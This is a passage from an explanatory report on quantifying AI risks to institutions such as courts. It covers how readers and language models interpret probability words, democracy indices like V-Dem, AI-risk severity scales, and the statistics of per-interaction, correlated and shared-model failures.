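The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave its terms official meanings, as Kent had hoped to do. "Likely" means a probability above 66 per cent and "very likely" above 90. "Unlikely" means below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. Psychologists tested how the public reads these terms in 25 samples from 24 countries, using 17 languages. In every sample, people's interpretations were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended.

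*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that compared two ways of explaining terms such as "likely". Some participants read sentences from IPCC reports with a link to the panel's official table of definitions. Their interpretations agreed with the table 27 per cent of the time. Others saw the numerical range in brackets after the word, and agreement rose to 40 per cent. That is still low, perhaps partly because the panel's categories overlap. A probability of 95 per cent is both "likely" and "very likely", but many readers would assume that "likely" stops at 90 per cent.

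The pull towards the middle is partly arithmetic. A reader who misjudges "very likely" can be far too low but at most ten points too high, so careless answers lower the average. Some people also seem to answer "50" when they mean "I don't know". Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a forecast about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive. Among those who saw only "likely" or "unlikely", 37 per cent put the intended probability within a point of 50. The share was 9 per cent among those who saw the word followed by a numerical range, and 6 per cent among those who saw only the range.

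Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test on 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports and the seven-phrase scale that US agencies now use. They measured how far each person's range for a word overlapped with the official one:

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word, with a link to the full table | 39% |
| The word, with the range on hovering the mouse over it | 40% |
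| The word, with the range in brackets | 66% |

A table elsewhere in a report helps readers little because most don't look at it. Fewer than half of those who had a link to the table clicked on it, and those who did consulted it for an average of two sentences out of eight. In the international experiment, participants opened the table about one time in eight.

Showing readers the table beforehand isn't enough either. Mandel and Irwin showed participants NATO's scale, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 per cent, just before the forecast and offered them a second look. When the forecast used only the word, 40 per cent of participants gave a best estimate inside the official range. The share was 69 per cent when the forecast gave the range, with or without the word. Some of these people may have copied a number from the screen, so the experiment shows that they knew what the forecaster meant,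 but not that they would have made better decisions.

### Base rates, severity and "a small probability"

A word's meaning also depends on the event it describes. Readers consider how often they think such events happen, so they may take "likely" rain to mean a higher probability in a wet month than in a dry one. Severity matters too, and readers can take the same word to mean one probability for an infection and another for a death. Training doesn't remove these effects. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, yet their interpretations varied with context as much as other people's.

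This is a problem for claims about institutions, because the outcomes are often rare and severe. Someone who has never seen a court system collapse might discount the word "likely" in a warning about it. Context doesn't always make a difference, though. Mandel and Irwin described the same outcome to some people as half the civilians surviving and to others as half dying, and found no clear effect on the probabilities people inferred.

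Two phrases can also convey similar probabilities but leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read climate forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took "unlikely" to mean about 24 per cent and "a small possibility" to mean about 19 per cent. But when participants had to choose a reason to complete a statement with "unlikely", 97 per cent chose one for why the event would not happen, compared with 20 per cent for "a small possibility".

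"Unlikely" also made scientists seem to disagree. In another experiment, participants read that the IPCC thought global warming of 3°C was "unlikely", and guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree. The guess was 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Some participants probably expected 3°C of warming themselves and assumed that scientists did too. This would fit a later experiment, in which the wording made little or no difference to how much people thought scientists agreed when the forecast went beyond what people already expected.

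The wording made no difference to concern in the 3°C experiment, but in the later one "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". A writer who wants officials to prepare for a 20 per cent chance that an appeal system will fail still has good reason to avoid "unlikely", because it turns their attention to the 80 per cent chance that it will not. Kent had noticed the same difficulty, and wrote in a footnote that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that "improbable" would make it sound more negative than the analyst intended.

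### How much accuracy do verbal categories lose?

Even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, grouping probabilities under a few of them might lose information, unless forecasters can't tell a 60 per cent chance from a 70 per cent one. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

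Friedman and colleagues replaced each numerical forecast with the midpoint of its category. On the official American scale, for example, "likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent, so forecasts of 58 and 79 per cent both became 67.5. They also tried seven equal bands, three bands for low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands for phrases such as "we believe", which indicate only that the writer thinks something is more likely than not. They then compared Brier scores before and after the replacement. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a higher score is worse. The table shows how much the scores worsened on the average question, with the median in brackets.

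| Categories | Everyone | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | "Superforecasters", the top 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official seven phrases | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

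Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their original forecasts were the most accurate. If a superforecaster gives a 3 per cent chance to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 25 per cent, the midpoint of the lower of two bands, raises the error to 0.0625, which is about 70 times as large but still not enormous.

For everyone else, the official seven phrases reduce accuracy by less than 1 per cent. This is a strong argument against writing "we believe" but a fairly weak one against a well-defined scale of seven phrases. However, the calculation assumes that readers know where each category begins and ends and use its midpoint. The experiments on climate and intelligence reports show that readers often don't, so the loss in practice is probably greater.

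After controlling for forecasting skill, Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy predicted almost none of the variation in how finely people could distinguish probabilities. People who had an hour's training tended to make finer distinctions, as did those who worked in teams. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories of probability.

People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues separated out the easy calls (near-certain forecasts made within two weeks of the deadline) and divided the rest into three groups by horizon. The losses were broadly similar in each group. But they say their data can't describe forecasts several years ahead, and a forecast about 2050 has a horizon more than 100 times longer than their average. The tournament's questions also had clear answers, whereas two observers might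 disagree about whether a court system had lost its independence.

A forecaster who can distinguish seven levels of probability for events next spring may manage only two or three for events in the middle of the century. Precision may even make forecasts worse. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below about 14 per cent or above about 86 per cent, rounding them to the middle of their band slightly improved the median score, although it worsened the average. So a figure of 0.5 per cent for a collapse decades away deserves suspicion.

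Even for distant events, a range such as "between 1 and 20 per cent" is better than "unlikely", because it shows readers how uncertain the author is instead of leaving them to guess. Broad categories are also a poor fit for rare disasters. The lowest of seven equal bands contains both 0.1 and 10 per cent, but for a harm of a given size, the expected damage is 100 times as great at 10 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

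### When language models read and write the words

Language models now draft and summarise reports, so a probability may pass through several of them before it reaches a minister. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave somewhat higher numbers, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest gap was for "possible", where the mean was about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model writes "unlikely" when its estimate matches the number it gives for that word, a human reader will tend to infer a probability lower than the model's estimate.

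Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and later asked the same model to turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. Four small models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, were off by 26 to 28 points, slightly worse than the 25 points they would have been off by if they had always answered 50. Small models are cheap, so it is tempting to use them to summarise documents in bulk.

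Knowing what a phrase means is different from using it correctly. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and say in words how sure they were, then estimated the probability for each phrase that best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" corresponded to a probability of 36 per cent, although people take it to mean about 85 per cent. "I think" corresponded to 71 per cent, so the more modest phrase was the better sign of a correct answer.

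These figures come from an older model and a few hundred training questions, and some are hard to believe. "Likely" came out at zero, which may reflect the fitting method more than GPT-4o. Duan and colleagues also found that what they learned from one model's phrases carried over only partly to others, so readers can't correct for the problem with a single conversion table. Neither team tested summaries of risk reports, but a summary that keeps the original author's "15 per cent" avoids converting the number into words and back.

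### "Significant", "widespread" and "systemic"

There is much less evidence on how people understand words for the size and spread of a harm. Wark's survey included nine such expressions, two of them about time, and respondents found most harder to quantify than "likely". About a third refused to give a figure for "significant" or "substantial" when it described a portion of something. The most common answer for both was 20 to 50 per cent. Forty per cent refused to quantify "many", and the most common range among the rest was 10 to 1,000. "The next few years" was a little easier to quantify, but respondents were divided between two to three, two to four and two to five years.

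Words such as "many" can add more uncertainty to a claim than the probability words that psychologists have studied closely. Suppose a report says "AI is likely to damage many of the country's 400 trial courts". If "likely" means 60 to 80 per cent and "many" means 10 to 400 courts, the expected number of damaged courts is between 6 and 320. "Likely" contributes a factor of only 1.3 to that range, while "many" contributes a factor of 40. The range doesn't include uncertainty about what "damage" means.

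Wark didn't ask about "widespread" or "systemic". "Widespread" could refer to the share of courts affected or to how far apart they are. A fault in ten courts, each in a different region, is widespread only in the second sense. "Systemic" has at least three plausible meanings. It could mean that most courts are failing, that failure in one court causes failure in others, or that the fault lies in rules that all courts follow. A survey like Wark's, with lawyers and officials as respondents, would show which meanings people have in mind. The experiments with brackets suggest that writers can make their meaning clearer without waiting for a survey by adding a number, as in "widespread (at least 100 of 400 courts)".

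### Why writers prefer words

Kent gave up trying to get his table adopted. His opponents, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a "bogus precision". The US National Intelligence Council similarly said in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The objection is fair against a single made-up figure but less persuasive against a range. On NATO's scale "unlikely" means 10 to 40 per cent, so a writer using that scale who prints the range claims no more precision than one who prints the word.

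Rounding the tournament forecasts mostly made them worse. Rounding pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, so it would have improved the forecasts if the main problem were that people are overconfident and become more so when asked for exact numbers.

Numerical ranges worked better than words on average, although some writers think their audience can't cope with numbers. Wintle and colleagues, like Mandel and Irwin, did find that less numerate people understood the official scales less well. But Mandel and Irwin also cite several studies in which people preferred to receive numbers, even though they preferred to use words themselves. Words are easier to produce but harder to check afterwards, which protects the writer more than the reader. Kent complained that analysts looked for an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

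Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit put figures such as "1/10" beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the practice and paid more attention to their judgements. This evidence is one participant's account of his own trial, so it shows that the practice is workable but not that it improved the forecasts.

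The best reason to avoid a number is that nobody can estimate one. Kent wanted a bare "possible" to signal this, but readers don't take it that way. Petridis and colleagues note that in earlier studies some people read the word as close to zero and others as close to 50 per cent. "We cannot estimate how likely this is" would be clearer. Kent thought analysts had little freedom to write such a sentence, because their superiors would ask what they were paid for.

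Writers can also use words to put a claim aside, which they can't do with numbers. Juanchich and colleagues think "unlikely" is a good choice when a claim deserves this, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. Kent thought the poets' strongest point was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that precision is lost on them. Mandel and Irwin's results partly support this, since about three in ten people who could see the numerical range still gave a best estimate outside it.

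## How can damage to an institution be measured?

Damage to a court system has no ready-made scale, unlike probability, which always runs from 0 to 100 per cent. An author who wants to replace "severe" with a number first has to decide what to measure. The obvious choice is performance, meaning how many cases the courts decide and how many they get wrong. An author could also measure whether judges are independent, whether the public trusts them, whether the system corrects its own mistakes, or whether it survives.

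These measures can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, a trial court starts using an AI drafting tool:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: cases decided in a year | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| Performance: wrong judgments | 50 (2%) | 56 (1.6%) |
| Independence: share of cases against the government that the government loses | 30% | 22% |
| Trust: share of residents who trust the court | 55% | 61% |
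| Correction: wrong judgments that appeal judges put right | 20 of 50 | 14 of 56 |
| Survival: is the court open? | Yes | Yes |

The court works faster, errs less often and is more popular, which a minister could call a success. But appeal judges now catch a smaller share of its errors, perhaps because the tool's mistakes come in fluent, well-organised text. The number of wrong judgments left standing rises from 30 to 42. That is still 1.2 per cent of all cases, so the average litigant has not benefited from the gain in accuracy. The fall in independence is harder to interpret. Judges may have become timid, or AI may have made claims cheaper to bring, so that more of the cases against the government are weak.

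*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) plots worldwide counts of journalists jailed or murdered because of their work. The number jailed has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. Someone who counted only murders would conclude that journalism was getting safer.

### How experts' answers become a score

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, is one of the largest attempts to measure qualities such as independence. Its latest data cover 179 countries in 2025, and some series go back to 1789. Researchers and other specialists score most of the indicators, typically with five or more people scoring each indicator for each country.

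V-Dem's *Judicial constraints on the executive index* (2015) describes a measure of how far a government respects the constitution and obeys court rulings, and how far judges can act independently. On a scale from 0 to 1, Bolivia and Lebanon both scored just above 0.2 in the 1950s. One of the underlying questions is how often the high court, in cases that matter to the government, simply decides as the government wishes. Experts choose one of five answers, from "always" to "never".

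Asking experts how often judges defer to the government would miss some of the damage that AI might do. If judges began deferring to a company's drafting tool, an expert could still truthfully answer that judges never defer to the government.

Suppose five experts place a court at 3, 3, 2, 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine these scores instead of simply averaging them. The model assumes that the court has a true level of independence, which nobody can observe directly, and that experts differ in how strict they are. One may answer "seldom" where another would answer "about half the time". The model estimates each expert's strictness together with the level of independence that best fits all the answers. It gives less weight to experts whose scores tend to move in the opposite direction from everyone else's. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain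 in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that greater disagreement generally produces a wider range of plausible scores, and that V-Dem carries this uncertainty through to its broader indices.

Those indices depend on a further choice, which is whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula for the Electoral Democracy Index. It is halfway between a product, in which one zero wipes out everything, and a weighted average, in which strengths compensate for weaknesses:

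Index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The letters stand for elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage and freedom of expression, each scored from 0 to 1. If a country with perfect scores lets its clean-elections score fall to 0.5, its index falls from 1 to 0.69. If the other four scores are already at 0.5, the same fall takes the index from 0.34 to 0.27. The same damage to elections thus lowers the index four times as much in the healthier country. An author who reports damage as a fall in such an index should also give the starting point.

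### How large is a large change?

In most countries the scores barely move from one year to the next. Knutsen and colleagues found that the average yearly change in the electoral index was tiny across a century of data. Even over the ten years to 2022, more than 100 countries showed no clear change, while 32 declined and 11 improved.

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the government to a measure of electoral democracy, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem found a larger one-year fall in only 36 of 25,464 yearly observations since 1789. The largest was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

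V-Dem's range for the American score in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62. This is a 68 per cent interval, so under the model there is about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. A fall of 0.18 is clearly detectable despite that uncertainty, but a fall of 0.03 would not be. A prediction that AI will lower a country's score by 0.03 may be right, but these data probably couldn't show it.

To say that an institution has failed, an author also has to set a threshold on the scale. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) forecasts declines in V-Dem indicators and sets the threshold at the lowest 20 per cent of past values. That suits a statistical model, but it doesn't correspond to any particular event, such as a government defying its highest court.

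### Are the experts too gloomy?

Little and Meng doubt that expert scores can establish a worldwide democratic decline. They looked for a decline in indicators that require little judgement and found little evidence of one. Governing parties lost elections about as often as they had in the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted time in office 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the years. An index that combined 12 such indicators was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been.

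They offer two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture, or experts may have become harsher because they now read much more about democratic decline. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but it assumes that strictness doesn't change over time.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, concede that the model would probably fail to detect the problem if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They looked for other signs of what they call "bad-vibes bias". General pessimism should lower scores for most countries and on most indicators, but most countries hadn't clearly declined, and scores for free expression had fallen more often than scores for vote buying. Experts can also revise their old scores, so those who had become more pessimistic might be expected to lower their scores for earlier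 years. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had revised any of the electoral scores since 2019, and the revisions didn't lean towards pessimism.

They also argue that an indicator can be objective and still be a bad measure. Any two people would agree on which countries have "democratic" in their official names, but North Korea is one of them. Countries score higher on Little and Meng's index if they have term limits, but Turkey adopted them while its president was gathering power.

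V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues later tested the gloom theory in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale where 0 is a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, this group rated their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the others. That difference could easily be chance, though the global question did make experts significantly gloomier about the quality of their country's restaurants.

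The experiment is only modest evidence against the bias. A single survey question can do little to make people more pessimistic when they have read about democratic decline for years, and the result is compatible with an effect of up to 0.11. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part. Still, Little and Meng have shown only that a bias is possible, and a small shift in experts' strictness could hardly explain a fall as large as the American one. It could explain a slight worldwide drift, which is closer in size to the effects researchers would need to detect to support most claims about AI.

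In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to approximate experts' scores from observable facts. Someone studying AI in the courts could do something similar on a small scale by asking experts to rate the quality of judges' reasoning and counting how many judgments cite cases that don't exist. If the ratings fell for years while the count stayed flat, that would be a reason to check whether the experts had changed their standards.

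### What trust surveys add

Expert scores leave out what ordinary people think, and Hartzog and Silbey's argument is partly about whether people still accept an institution's decisions. Pollsters measure this. Gallup, for example, has asked Americans since 1973 how much confidence they have in various institutions. In June 2022, 25 per cent had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the Supreme Court, down from 36 per cent a year earlier.

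A percentage of people is easier to understand than 0.57 on an index, and its sampling error is easy to calculate. If two polls each survey 1,000 randomly chosen people, a change of up to about four points could be due to chance. A ministry could detect smaller changes by surveying more people.

The level of trust in an institution doesn't show whether the institution deserves it. Confidence in a court may fall because the court has exposed a corrupt judge, or stay high because the government has closed the newspaper that would have exposed one. Supporters of a party may also lose confidence in a court because it ruled against their side. A fall in trust is a harm in itself if people stop obeying judgments or bringing their disputes to court, but somebody has to read the judgments to find out whether they have got worse.

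### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

Researchers who want to compare damage to institutions with other harms often use a severity scale, an ordered list of levels with example outcomes, called anchors, for each. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used one in a Delphi study, a survey in which 272 AI experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. They adapted it partly from a framework for AI harm by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It has five levels and ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. These are three of the ten at the top two levels:

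| Level | Democratic norms | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, severe | "Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

Economists have a standard way to compare the last two columns. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay, or accept in extra wages, for a small change in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of roughly $13 million. At that rate:

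- 1 million deaths × $13 million = $13 trillion
- $100 billion ÷ $13 million = about 7,700 deaths

The "catastrophic" level begins at $100 billion in financial losses, or at deaths valued at $13 trillion, which is 130 times as much. Economists use lower values for poorer countries, but the two thresholds would match only if each life were valued at $100,000. A disaster that killed 7,700 people and did no other damage would be rated "severe", even though a financial loss of equal value would be rated "catastrophic".

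Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Any of the kinds of harm could make an outcome count as catastrophic, and $100 billion is a much lower threshold than a million deaths, so some of that probability may come from expensive events that kill few people.

The democratic anchors fit even less well. An authoritarian takeover of a country of 300 million people is in the same row as a loss of at most $10 billion, or about $33 per person. The step up to level 5 is also unclear because it combines reach ("global") with permanence ("lock-in"), so a permanent takeover of one country could belong in either row.

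Saeri and colleagues doubt the equivalence themselves. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The money column also has a gap. When six experts tested a draft of the scale, they thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left a loss of $50 billion without a level. They think fixing the scale properly would take a separate Delphi study.

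### Why money fails, and what a ranking can do instead

Only part of the damage to a democracy can be priced in dollars, such as the cost of retrying cases or training new judges. The rule of law has no market price because nobody buys or sells it, and asking people what they would pay for it gives more weight to those with more money. Market prices also depend on the rule of law. A house is worth what buyers will pay for it partly because courts will protect their title. The statistical value of a life is also hard to apply to very large losses, because it comes from people's choices about small risks and was never meant for the loss of a large part of humanity. At $13 million each, 100 million deaths would come to $1,300 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year.

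Lawyers face the same difficulty with the EU's AI Act, which applies its definition of risk to fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that some scholars consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right at all. The paper argues instead that numbers can help if regulators consider severity first and weigh the possible harm against a system's purpose. But it warns that companies may engage in "risk hacking" if they can choose the method themselves, since they could pick a unit that makes their own products look harmless.

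An ordinal ranking does not need a unit. Most people would agree that an authoritarian takeover is worse than systematic voter suppression, the scale's level 3 anchor, though they could not say how many times worse. Once people agree on a ranking, an expert can give the probability of harm at level 4 or above, and a reader can compare two risks on that basis, provided the anchors on each row are comparable.

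The levels in a ranking can't be meaningfully added or averaged, because their numbers only give an order. Two harms at level 2 don't add up to one at level 4. Suppose risk A is certain to cause harm at level 3, while risk B has an even chance of level 1 and level 5. Both average 3, but A would cost at most $100 million, while B's expected cost would be at least $50 billion. The averages also depend on how the levels are numbered. If the fifth level were called 10 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but B's average would rise to 5.5.

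Saeri and colleagues nevertheless report average severity on the scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between AI developers both average 3.49, although experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe and competition a 16.6 per cent chance. The study also gives the full spread of probabilities, which shows this difference.

Knutsen and colleagues make the same objection to Little and Meng's index. The index includes a seven-point scale of how competitive a legislature is, and the first five points all describe legislatures in which the opposition has no seats. Moving from 1 to 5 may therefore matter less than moving from 5 to 6, but averaging gives it four times the weight.

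### How long does the damage last?

When a harm has a natural unit, its duration is easy to include in the measurement. A tool that causes 2,000 wrong judgments in one year and is then withdrawn does less damage than one that causes 100 a year for thirty years, for a total of 3,000. The slower harm could easily attract less attention because no single year looks alarming.

Reversibility needs a separate description, since part of an institution may recover while another part doesn't. After a court switches off a faulty tool, the error rate might return to normal within months and the backlog of appeals within three years. Informal norms, which North thought were slow to change, could take much longer to recover.

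The size of a decline is a poor guide to whether it will last. The Dutch fall in 1940 is the steepest in V-Dem's democracy data, yet the Netherlands was a democracy again soon after the occupation ended. It still had politicians, judges and voters who remembered how democracy worked. A slower decline, such as the loss of skills that Hartzog and Silbey describe, can leave an institution without people who know how it worked.

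This is a reason to give special weight to a system's capacity to correct its mistakes. A court with a high error rate and a strong appeal system can improve, while one with fewer errors and no working appeals has no reliable way to find out what it is getting wrong. The Delphi study's scale barely covers this capacity. Its environmental column distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage, but the only comparable term in the democratic column is "lock-in", at the top of the scale.

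### How much of the damage is due to AI?

The Delphi study left its baseline unclear, and one expert asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference from a world without AI. The study's two scenarios don't resolve this because both include AI. They differ in how much governments and companies do about its risks.

Horwitz's point that the decline began before AI also applies to democracy and trust scores. Pew Research Center notes that the American score on V-Dem's liberal index has been below 0.80 since 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Gallup's figure for the Supreme Court also predates ChatGPT. V-Dem attributes the steep fall of 2025 mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency. AI may have contributed, but the score doesn't show how much.

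A ministry could isolate a tool's effect by choosing at random which courts get it. Suppose every trial court averages 50 wrong judgments a year. The ministry gives the tool to 20 courts chosen by lottery and keeps it out of 20 others. A year later, the courts with the tool average 60 wrong judgments and those without it average 55. Comparing the first group with its previous year would suggest that the tool caused ten extra wrong judgments per court, but comparing it with the second group suggests that the tool caused only five.

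Even that might be partly luck. With 20 courts in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.4 errors, so a gap of five is suggestive but not conclusive. With 200 in each group, that difference would shrink to about 0.8, and a gap of five would be very hard to explain by chance. Real courts vary more than this calculation assumes, so a ministry would need more courts or more years of data.

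Most courts won't adopt AI by lottery. Those with the worst backlogs may buy it first, and their error rates might have risen anyway. Researchers can compare the change in error rates at courts that adopted AI with the change at courts that didn't, rather than comparing their final rates. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which researchers can partly check by looking at the years before any court had the tool.

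Trust is harder to study this way, because people form opinions about the courts from national news as well as from their local court. Researchers could show the same judgment to two random groups, tell only one that a judge had used AI to draft it, and compare how fair each group thinks it is. That would measure the effect of knowing about AI use in a single case, but not the effect of ten years of stories about it.

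Effects that reach every court at once are the hardest to isolate. In the lottery example, errors also rose from 50 to 55 in the courts without the tool. Caseloads may have grown for ordinary reasons, or lawyers everywhere may have started filing long AI-written arguments that judges had no time to check. If the second explanation is right, AI caused all ten extra errors in the courts with the tool, but the experiment would detect only five.

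## How can the reach of a harm be counted?

A trial in a few dozen courts can show how much an AI tool changes the error rate where judges use it. To know how the tool affects a whole legal system, a ministry also has to measure how far its effects spread. It could measure exposure, incidence or concentration. Exposure is the number of people, cases or organisations that use or encounter an AI system. Incidence is the number it harms. Concentration is how unevenly the harm is distributed, for instance whether a few courts suffer most of it.

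None of these means much without a denominator. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's 400 trial courts decide a million cases a year:

| What is counted | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of courts | 300 courts use a drafting tool | 400 courts (75%) |
| Exposure of cases | Judges use it in 200,000 cases | 1 million cases (20%) |
| Incidence | The tool causes 2,000 wrong judgments | 200,000 exposed cases (1%), or all 1 million (0.2%) |
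| Concentration | 12 courts issue 1,000 of those wrong judgments | 300 courts with the tool (4%) |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the 0.2 per cent, and a critic could just as truthfully quote the 75 per cent. A litigant whose judge uses the tool should care about the 1 per cent. The ministry should probably look first at the 12 courts, because whatever they do differently accounts for half the damage.

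Exposure is usually the easiest to count because suppliers know who their customers are, so people tend to use it as a measure of harm. But a chatbot could discuss an election with ten million voters and change very few votes. Exposure can also be indirect. A judge who has never used an AI tool may follow a false statement of law in a judgment that another judge drafted with one.

### One interaction or a whole year?

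The probability of a harm depends on which event the author has in mind. Gasiola and colleagues, in their paper on the EU's AI Act, illustrate this with a forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain. It could mean that rain falls at some point on 40 per cent of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40 per cent of the day, in which case anyone who stays out all day is almost certain to get wet.

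Similarly, an AI system can look very safe per interaction and very dangerous per year. If each interaction has a probability *p* of causing harm, and there are *n* independent interactions, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected number of harms is *n* × *p*. With one harm per million interactions and ten million interactions a year:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes harm | 0.0001% |
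| Someone who uses the system 1,000 times a year suffers harm that year | 0.1% |
| At least one interaction causes harm that year | 99.995% |
| Expected number of harms that year | 10 |

The chance of at least one harm is a poor measure of reach because it soon approaches 100 per cent as use grows. If use grew to a billion interactions, the expected number of harms would rise from ten to 1,000, but the chance of at least one would hardly change. An author who writes that AI "will almost certainly" cause a wrongful conviction may be right, but readers still won't know whether to expect one or a thousand.

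Small tests can't rule out a rate of harm that matters across millions of interactions. If a company runs 10,000 test interactions and sees no harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, ten million interactions would produce 3,000 harms. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company that assigns zero probability to harms it hasn't observed has a reason to collect as little data as possible. They recommend asking for estimates under several definitions of the event.

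### When many courts rely on the same model

The formula assumes that one harmful interaction doesn't make another more likely. That is reasonable for typing errors but not for a flaw in a model that everyone uses. Suppose the system is normally harmless, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a bad update makes it harm a user in one of every 10,000 interactions. The expected number of harms is still one per million interactions, or ten a year. But the chance of any harm in a year falls from 99.995 per cent to 1 per cent, and if harm does occur, there will be about 1,000 cases.

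Failures don't have to be perfectly linked for this to matter. If each of *n* courts has a probability *p* of failing, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If 400 courts each have a 10 per cent chance of being harmed, the standard deviation of the number harmed is 6 when there is no correlation between courts. With a correlation of 0.05, it rises to about 27, the same as if the courts were in 19 independent groups, with all the courts in a group either harmed or unharmed together. A correlation that small would be hard to notice by comparing two courts, but it makes a very bad year across the country much more likely.

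Using several suppliers makes it less likely that every court fails but more likely that some do. Suppose 400 courts are split evenly among four products, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. If all the courts shared one product, there would be a 10 per cent chance that they all failed. With four products, that chance drops to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least 100 courts fail rises from 10 to 34 per cent. A ministry might well prefer this, since 300 working courts can take over cases from 100 broken ones. But products built on the same underlying model may share its faults, which would leave the ministry with less protection than it thinks.

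For shared failures, counting by model makes more sense than counting by court. An author should state what share of courts depends on each model and how likely that model is to fail, as well as the average risk per court.

### Invented citations in court

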